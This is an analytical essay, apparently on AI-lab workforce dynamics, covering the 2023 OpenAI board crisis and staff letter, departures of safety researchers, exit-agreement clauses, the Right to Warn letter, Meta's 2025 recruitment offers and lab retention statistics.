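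At 1:16 on Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would give every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay. She said she and her colleagues were taking this promise out of the public letter and passing it on privately. The version quoted in TRT World's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus to join ex-CEO Altman* therefore mentions the jobs but not the pay.

Nearly 500 people had signed before the letter became public. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the count above 700 by Monday afternoon. It reached 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97%, though many accounts give 95%. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

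Staff wrote in the letter that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and should resign. They also alleged, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), that the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

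### The people who did not sign

The Irish Times counted only 23 employees who had not signed the letter by Monday night. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* identified four people who apparently never did: Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. Leike led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, and the team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on that team, Kokotajlo worked on governance, and O'Keefe worked on policy.

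Some of them opposed the board. Leike publicly called on the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner later said he also thought they should resign, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He had felt pressure to sign it.

All four had left OpenAI by the middle of May 2024, but Transformer was writing about people who had left, so its list can't show that refusing to sign made anyone more likely to leave. Aschenbrenner's case is more troubling. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". OpenAI reportedly dismissed him for leaking information, which he disputes.

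### Why so many signed

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman. Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" unless he came back. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark). Split evenly among 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each, although other shareholders could sell too and long-serving staff presumably held much more than new ones. The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, and OpenAI completed it by February 2024 at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's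 *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Staff had reasons to doubt Microsoft's offer to match their pay, so it did not necessarily remove this motive. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report, put a typical OpenAI starting salary at $300,000 and a typical share package at $2 million over four years. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match this, and some employees thought it unlikely to do so. Most did not really want to work there. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, said a former employee had called the threat to move to Microsoft a bluff. If so, the people who signed were trying to restore OpenAI as it had been before Altman was fired, including the share sale.

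Loyalty to Altman surely mattered as well. He had said that he approved every hire himself, so most employees owed him their jobs. One signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". An outsider's essay, Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, argued that money was only part of the explanation and credited the culture, in which small teams mixed researchers with product staff and almost everyone had the same job title.

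But some of the people who signed distrusted Altman. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying" and helped to dismiss him, then signed the letter demanding his return. Murati had also complained to the board about how Altman managed the company, yet she was the first to sign, according to China Entrepreneur magazine's account (2026) of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

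Sutskever explained in his testimony that he wanted to stop the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Greed does not explain his behaviour very well, because he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and he had voted to dismiss Altman despite holding a stake that by 2026 he valued at about $7 billion. He told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

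Other employees could have reasoned as he did. Someone who believed that whoever builds AGI first will shape the future, and that their colleagues were the best people to build it, would have cared more about keeping the team together than about which directors oversaw it. Even a safety researcher might have preferred to follow the team to Microsoft rather than stay at OpenAI after most of its staff had left.

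This was an odd way to be loyal to OpenAI's mission, though, because the staff were threatening to join one of the world's largest companies, where the non-profit board would have no authority over them. They were also outraged at being told that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with its mission. That was a tactless thing to tell people whose jobs were at risk, but if OpenAI exists to benefit humanity rather than itself, there must be some circumstances in which it should close. Perhaps the staff accepted this in principle but saw no evidence that such circumstances had arisen. Or perhaps they had stopped distinguishing between the mission and the company, which is the danger in hiring people who believe strongly in the mission.

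Many employees also felt pressure from colleagues to sign, according to the Business Insider report. Senior managers had organised the letter, and it circulated overnight among frightened people. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Signing also became safer as the list grew. If ten people threaten to resign, they may have to do it, but if 700 do, the board will probably give in and nobody will have to leave. Refusing became riskier, since a returning chief executive could easily find out who the few remaining holdouts were. The final 200 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 200.

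The directors made all this worse by explaining so little. In a memo on Sunday night, they told staff that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Toner later gave more detail in an interview, including the claim that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the 2026 trial, she said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, which is hard to convey in a short statement. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen as chief executive, said they had handled the dismissal very badly. An employee with no strong feelings about Altman could reasonably conclude that these directors should not be in charge.

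All of these motives were reasons to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how much each one mattered. Money and fear of collapse probably explain why the letter was nearly unanimous, because almost everyone had pay or shares to lose, and it is hard to believe that 97% of any workforce is devoted to its boss or has strong views on its charter. Fewer than one in twenty Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, which challenged management and offered them no financial reward. At OpenAI, the remaining executives and the biggest investor favoured signing, and employees had a financial reason to do so.

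### What a board can do when the staff can leave together

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to review the affair, found that they had acted within their broad discretion. But they had no means of keeping the company together afterwards. California's ban on non-competes left every employee free to start work for a rival that week, and Microsoft had computing power ready for them. Altman told Murati that if his return failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip [intellectual property]". Other employers were recruiting too, as *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described. Murati worried about losing researchers to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and to Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

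A board in this position can remove a chief executive only if it can persuade enough staff to stay or is willing to lose the company. OpenAI's directors hinted that they were willing and held firm for a day or so, but they eventually settled.

The directors might have won with better preparation. WilmerHale found that they had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. They would have been in a stronger position if they had waited a few weeks for the share sale to finish and then explained their reasons to staff in detail. The defence of their haste is that any warning would have reached Altman, who could then have tried to remove one of them first. If so, even a careful board would find it hard to dismiss a chief executive, because it can't prepare others for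 the decision without alerting the chief executive too.

OpenAI's own account is much more positive. In a message OpenAI published on 29 November 2023, Altman told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee" and praised them for standing firm for each other, the company and the mission. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review of his removal, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

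Not everyone trusted the review. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that employees could not give the investigators information confidentially. Toner and McCauley responded to Altman's reinstatement by saying that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

The staff defeated the only body with the authority to make a decision about safety against the chief executive's wishes, although Altman's dismissal was not such a decision if WilmerHale was right. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She was a witness for Musk, who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was not about whether the board had been right to dismiss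 Altman.

### The safety researchers leave

Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left OpenAI between February and May 2024. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, resigned in February, and Ryan Lowe, who also worked on alignment, left in March. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe left in April, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov that month for leaking. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May.

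Leike publicly explained his departure, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities before reaching "a breaking point". He said his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) noted reports that the company had failed to deliver it.

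The promise mattered because insiders could easily check it and because, unlike a general statement about valuing safety, it committed chips that the company could otherwise use to train or run products. A safety team brings in no revenue of its own, so when chips are scarce it depends on leaders keeping their word. Neither account gives the share the team received, so it is impossible to tell how far OpenAI fell short.

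On 17 May 2024 OpenAI said it was closing the Superalignment team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". This could be sensible, since safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate department would, but few of the team's members remained. Excluding administrative and communications staff, ten people had contributed to the team's December 2023 announcement of a grants programme, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later.

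At the end of 2024, OpenAI also disbanded Campbell's team, which advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. It offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

These departures fit Hirschman's prediction that the strongest critics go first when leaving is easy. Hiring can then complete the change. According to Fortune, new employees at OpenAI often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas many early staff had come from AI research or safety communities. Dario Amodei and several safety-minded colleagues had already left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Still, eight people is a small number, two of them did not choose to go, and only Leike and Kokotajlo gave such blunt reasons.

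### How the exit agreements worked

On the day OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the news site Vox reported one reason former employees might keep quiet. OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage Willison (2024) quoted. Five days later, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

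OpenAI employees earned equity as "units", which vested over time. When they left, they received a letter requiring them to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units that had already vested. The accompanying papers included the clause against criticism. A contract normally gives each side something in return for its promises, but departing employees who promised never to criticise OpenAI received only equity they had already earned.

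The time to decide could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. A company representative warned a departing employee that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

If the employee still refused to sign, OpenAI could punish them in two ways. The founding documents of the company that managed the equity contained clauses that would cancel the employee's vested units, and they gave that company complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers. One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, and OpenAI then told him that he would be excluded from future sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, he would have had no practical way to sell his equity.

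Suppose an engineer joins with a package worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years, and leaves after two. At either Google or OpenAI, the engineer would lose the unvested $1 million. A Google engineer would keep the vested $1 million, but before May 2024 an OpenAI engineer had to choose between keeping it and being free to criticise the company.

Traditional technology companies also use non-disparagement clauses, but they usually offer something extra in return, such as severance pay, so someone who refuses to sign loses only that. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Technology workers think of vested shares as wages already paid, which is partly why the news caused such anger inside OpenAI.

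### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Most people gave in and signed the exit agreement, according to Vox, but Kokotajlo did not. He wrote that he had left after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company in future.

Kokotajlo is the kind of person optimists about lab staff have in mind, someone whose sense of duty outweighs a large financial threat. But the others who left had also worked at a company with a grand moral purpose, and most of them gave in to the threat. A lab therefore can't rely on having someone like him whenever something goes wrong.

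Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company wrote to former employees the next day, saying it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. Under that promise, Kokotajlo should have kept his equity, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

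Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. Vox found his signature on the April 2023 founding documents that contained the clauses, and Kwon's on the letter with the 60-day rule. This doesn't prove Altman knew about the clauses, since executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read carefully. When Vox asked how the clauses had been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor.

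OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But when Vox published its report, the company had not promised to stop excluding critics from share sales.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it and strong financial reasons not to. They said that until governments oversee these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection was little help, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks were not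 yet subject to any law.

They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
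4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request was the most radical, because almost every employer forbids disclosing confidential information. But the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name as former employees, while two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only named signatory still working at a lab. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, although 747 people at the company had signed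 the letter supporting the chief executive. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the thirteen signatories' letter.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little the group alleged. In the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. That is plausible, since Kokotajlo would still have had an ordinary duty to keep company secrets after refusing the exit papers. But confidentiality also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the signatories knew of something serious or mainly feared what might come later.

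OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". It had also set up an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, although The Decoder noted that Altman was a member of the committee. A company hotline partly meets the second request, but gives staff no independent organisation to turn to. The dispute over how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to outsiders about safety continued in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

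## Meta's offers of 2025: how far money moves researchers

In the summer of 2025 Meta offered some researchers at rival labs very large sums to move. Staying now meant giving up money, as leaving OpenAI had under its exit agreements. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so few researchers would have joined it out of a sense of duty to humanity. Its offers were therefore a rough test of whether mission or money kept people at their labs.

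### What Meta offered

Meta's Llama 4 model got a poor reception in the spring of 2025. In June Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up with the leading labs. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run the new organisation. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, treat the investment as mainly a way to hire Wang and his best staff.

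The most famous figure came from Sam Altman, head of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta had offered people at his company signing bonuses of $100 million. The newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that $100 million was the total pay in some offers, not a signing bonus, and that only a small number of leadership roles attracted such offers. According to Quartz, some researchers linked to Meta called the figures "fake news". Bosworth's version is the most believable because he had good reason to play the sums down and still confirmed that some offers reached $100 million.

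The larger figures are less certain. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, but Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said this was false. Bloomberg reported about $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models. That was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported the highest offer, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Jacobs noted in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* that this total depended on bonuses and on how Meta's shares performed, and Meta dismissed the figures as exaggerated.

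Reports also conflict on when the recruits would own their shares. Fortune (2025) described share grants that often vested immediately. Bloomberg reported that grants were typically tied to performance and might take longer than the usual four years to vest. Somebody who left after a few months would keep far more of the grant if it vested immediately.

Even the smallest of these sums is far outside the normal range for technology workers. In 2026, Apple gave many of its hardware designers share bonuses of $200,000 to $400,000, vesting over four years, to keep them from leaving, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. That adds at most $100,000 a year to their pay.

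AI researchers' pay had been pulling away from other engineers' pay for some time before Meta's offers raised it further. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the highest pay for AI specialists at about $500,000 in 2017, and pay for top-level software engineers above $700,000 around 2023. By early June 2025, before most of Meta's offers became public, some leading researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

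### Who accepted and who refused

Meta soon hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies. Ten came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining at Google, also joined. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, where he was chief executive, to run AI products at Meta, even though the start-up had an unusually explicit mission. Ilya Sutskever had founded it after leaving OpenAI. Zuckerberg also agreed to buy the venture capital firm that Gross had founded with Nat Friedman, another of his recruits.

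Meta was not trying to hire all of OpenAI's staff, who then numbered about 3,000, so the share of offers that researchers accepted would be a more useful figure than ten people as a share of staff. Neither Meta nor its rivals have published it. Altman told his staff that Meta "didn't get their top people". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that most of his employees who had offers turned them down and that some "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2025). Both men were trying to keep their remaining staff, so their accounts should be treated with some caution.

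Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former colleagues. She rejected Zuckerberg's attempt to buy the company, and he then approached more than a dozen of her staff individually. All of them refused, including Tulloch. Jacobs took this as evidence of "a new ethos" among leading engineers, who wanted to shape their own company and were wary of using a breakthrough technology mainly to sell advertisements.

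Tulloch rejoined Meta in October 2025, having worked there for 11 years before moving to OpenAI. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta* (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025) quotes a statement from the start-up that he had left "for personal reasons". He had earlier refused an offer from Meta reported to be worth $1.5 billion. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* implies that he returned on that package, but neither side has disclosed what he accepted. Meta may have improved its terms, he may have lost faith in the start-up, or he may have had an unrelated reason.

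Tulloch's refusal of Meta's offer looked in August like evidence that mission matters more than money, but by mid-October he had joined the company. A refusal shows what someone thought of one offer at one time, and they can change their mind when the terms or the alternatives change.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

In a memo to OpenAI's researchers, Altman called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*). He wrote that he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was, and that although there would always be some mercenaries, "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He presumably meant that people who believe in their work will stay through difficult periods, while people who came for money will leave for a better offer. He predicted that Meta's approach would cause "very deep cultural problems".

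In the memo, Altman also gave his researchers financial reasons to stay. According to Gizmodo, he said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. TipRanks, citing Wired, quotes him as seeing "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock". TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* fairly objected that he was using the same kind of inducement he criticised. A researcher who stayed because they agreed about the shares had made an investment decision, but outsiders could not tell this apart from loyalty to the mission.

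Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The comparison was odd, since researchers don't belong to their employer, but he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, clearly took the threat seriously. According to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, Chen said senior leaders were working around the clock to talk to people with offers and the company was "recalibrating comp".

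OpenAI was already spending heavily on its staff before this. Nolan reported that when Safe Superintelligence tried to recruit from it, OpenAI made counter-offers with retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more. Its share-based pay had grown more than fivefold in a year, to $4.4 billion, which exceeded its revenue. By the start of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, it was offering more share-based pay than its competitors, had given out retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, and had shortened the wait before new employees' stock options vested.

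Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive because the new employee runs less risk of losing the shares. But it also makes it harder to keep people, since they give up less by leaving. It could help safety by letting employees resign in protest at a smaller financial loss, though OpenAI seems to have made the change to win recruits, so this would be a side effect.

Amodei refused to bid, writing to all of Anthropic's staff that the company would not "compromise our compensation principles, our principles of fairness" to answer individual offers (Shibu, 2025, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*). Anthropic makes fixed offers according to an employee's level, and Amodei reportedly believed that bidding for individuals would hurt its culture (Fortune, 2025). If employees know that a colleague at their level now earns ten times as much after threatening to leave, they have a reason to use any recruiter's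 call to negotiate their own pay.

He also pointed to "selection effects". If the people who care least about Anthropic's purpose are the most likely to accept Meta's money, each departure makes Anthropic's staff slightly more devoted on average and Meta's slightly less. On this view, a lab that refuses to match offers loses some good researchers but learns which of its researchers are committed.

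The argument is sound up to a point, but it also applies to Anthropic's own recruits. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's shares had risen sharply and it was close to a stock market listing. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported, citing an unnamed source, that Amodei was worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. Anthropic had stuck to its principles on pay rather than try to outbid Meta, but it couldn't easily stop investors from driving up its share price, which attracted people motivated by money.

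### The recruits a year later

Some people left Meta's new organisation almost immediately. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. According to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta confirmed Knight's departure but said that Verma and another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, had never started work in its core lab. Gizmodo cited a count of at least eight departures from the wider superintelligence team in the first two months, which a Meta spokesperson called normal. Some of the eight had been at Meta for years, so they were not new recruits who took the money and quickly left.

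Pang's departure is more unusual. He left for OpenAI after about seven months, despite a package worth more than $200 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. OpenAI had been pursuing him for much of that time. If his shares were vesting over four years or more, he gave up most of the package. But OpenAI's terms are not public either, and it may have made up the loss with equity he expected to grow faster. His move shows that a very large package can fail to keep someone, but it is poor evidence that he stopped caring about money.

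Tulloch resigned in September 2026, after less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. He may have waited out of professional pride, or because a bonus depended on the launch.

Meta nevertheless got a lot for its money, rebuilding its AI organisation from a very weak position in about a year. Muse Spark, the new team's first model, appeared in April 2026 and trailed the best Chinese open models on most benchmarks. But three months later, Kan and colleagues judged that Meta had the best chance of any company of catching OpenAI and Anthropic. People also kept joining, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI. Meta was able to assemble a capable team with high pay, even though some of its most expensive members soon left.

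Meta had less success when it hired for safety. In June 2026 it recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses, and four months later it let them go. Stone said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" because of different ways of working, and that Meta remained committed to safety, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. The two sides may just have got on badly, but four months is barely enough time for a group to learn where a company's hazards are, let alone to earn enough trust to stop anything.

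### How Thinking Machines lost its founders

Thinking Machines kept its team together despite Meta's offers in the summer of 2025, but lost four co-founders within a year. Their careers show how small the field of frontier research is. The account of their moves below combines reports from Axios, Calcalist, and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

| Co-founder | Before Thinking Machines | After Thinking Machines |
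|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, then OpenAI | Meta (October 2025); resigned September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI | OpenAI (early 2026), then Google |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | OpenAI (early 2026), then Meta (August 2026) |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | OpenAI, according to The Information (summer 2026) |

All four went first to a company where they had worked before. This makes it hard to see them as devoted to Thinking Machines' mission, but it doesn't mean they left for money. Weng, for example, said being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused role.

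New labs also have more difficulty getting chips. Fortune (2026) explained that the largest companies get priority from Nvidia, the main supplier, or have their own chips and data centres, while a start-up may struggle to get what it needs. Thinking Machines had released only one product by January 2026 and had said little about how it would make money. A researcher might have believed in Murati's plans and still thought the company was unlikely to carry them out.

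By April 2026 the start-up had raised $2 billion, grown to about 130 people and hired Soumith Chintala, the creator of the widely used software PyTorch, from Meta. But by then Meta had hired five members of the start-up's founding team one at a time, after Zuckerberg failed to buy the company or recruit its staff together.

### What researchers want besides money

Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. A researcher who can't get enough chips may see someone else prove a good idea first. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although much of it would serve advertising and recommendations. Some recruits may have valued access to that computing power more than another $10 million.

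Researchers may move for more computing power whether they are sincerely committed to a mission or only want to build the best model, so this motive does not fit neatly into Altman's contrast between missionaries and mercenaries. Jan Leike, whose safety team at OpenAI had been short of computing power, moved to Anthropic, another frontier lab.

A person may also want a say in a lab's decisions because they worry about how the technology will turn out, or because they enjoy being in charge. A recruiter described the mix of motives to Axios as partly money and "some ego about changing the world".

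Axios also found some evidence that researchers feel they are running out of time to profit from their skills. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that clients with large shareholdings often ask what will happen if their lucrative careers don't last. This is better evidence than the professor's prediction in Field and colleagues' interviews because it concerns people making decisions about their own money, but it comes from an adviser whose clients are unusually wealthy.

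Constant turnover harms safety, regardless of anyone's motives. Research teams rely on trust and unwritten knowledge, and departures weaken both. Turnover also increases the risk of normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept lower standards. A researcher who joins after a lab has shortened a safety test has never seen the longer version and may not know there is anything to object to.

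### SignalFire's retention figures

Individual stories can't show whether one lab holds its staff better than another. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tried to measure this with a two-year retention rate, the share of people hired who are still at the company two years later. It gave these results:

| Company | Two-year retention rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
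| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

SignalFire published the report on 20 May 2025, before Meta Superintelligence Labs existed, so the figures can't show how well anyone resisted Meta's offers. They cover people hired at least two years earlier, between 2021 and early 2023 according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The data came from LinkedIn profiles, which are self-reported and sometimes out of date, and included all kinds of employees, not only researchers. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new.

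Anthropic had only 85 employees in early 2023 by Pasricha's count, so its rate is probably based on about a hundred hires, and its lead over DeepMind on two or three people. The 13-percentage-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

Meta's 64% retention rate is not comparable with the others. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees on LinkedIn, so the figure includes people who worked on advertising or in the legal department. Meta also cut about 21,000 jobs between November 2022 and the spring of 2023, when many people in the sample were recent hires, and SignalFire did not say that it excluded layoffs. A good part of Meta's low rate may therefore reflect layoffs rather than resignations.

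The movement between labs partly reflects their size. OpenAI had about two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic in 2023, so if engineers at each company had been equally likely to join the other, about two and a half would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The actual ratio was more than three times that, assuming SignalFire simply counted moves. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had many jobs to fill, which would raise the ratio, but engineers do seem to have preferred it.

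SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture, citing autonomy, intellectual debate, flexible working and little emphasis on job titles, as well as Claude's popularity among programmers. It did not mention concern about AI risk. Nolan added the company's commitment to safety and gave Leike as an example. Both explanations are plausible, but the retention data can't confirm either, because LinkedIn doesn't record why people leave.

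SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention rates for the labs, but reported that about 9% of engineers leave the largest technology companies, presumably each year. At that rate, about 83% of a group would remain after two years, slightly more than the 80% in the earlier report for Anthropic. The comparison favours the large companies, because new hires usually leave sooner than established staff. Even so, it makes Anthropic's figure weaker evidence of an unusually devoted workforce.

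Other measures give different rankings. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire's later finding that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left. An analysis by Zeki Data, described by Fortune (2026), showed OpenAI and Anthropic gaining talent while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta struggled.

### Why staying does not prove devotion

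Suppose a lab gives a new engineer shares worth $1 million, vesting evenly over four years. At that price, the shares add $250,000 a year to the engineer's pay, and an engineer who leaves after two years forfeits $500,000. Now suppose the share price rises tenfold during those two years. The grant is then worth $10 million and half of it has vested, so an engineer who leaves forfeits $5 million. At the new price, each of the two remaining years adds $2.5 million to the engineer's pay.

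A rapidly growing lab would have high retention even if it had hired no engineers who cared about its mission, because they would still have an excellent reason to stay.

Anthropic's shares have risen far more than tenfold. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) calculated that an employee who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and restrictions on selling. OpenAI's value was also rising quickly, so equity alone does not explain its lower retention rate. But rising equity gave employees at both companies a financial reason to stay, so neither company's retention rate can be treated as a measure of belief.

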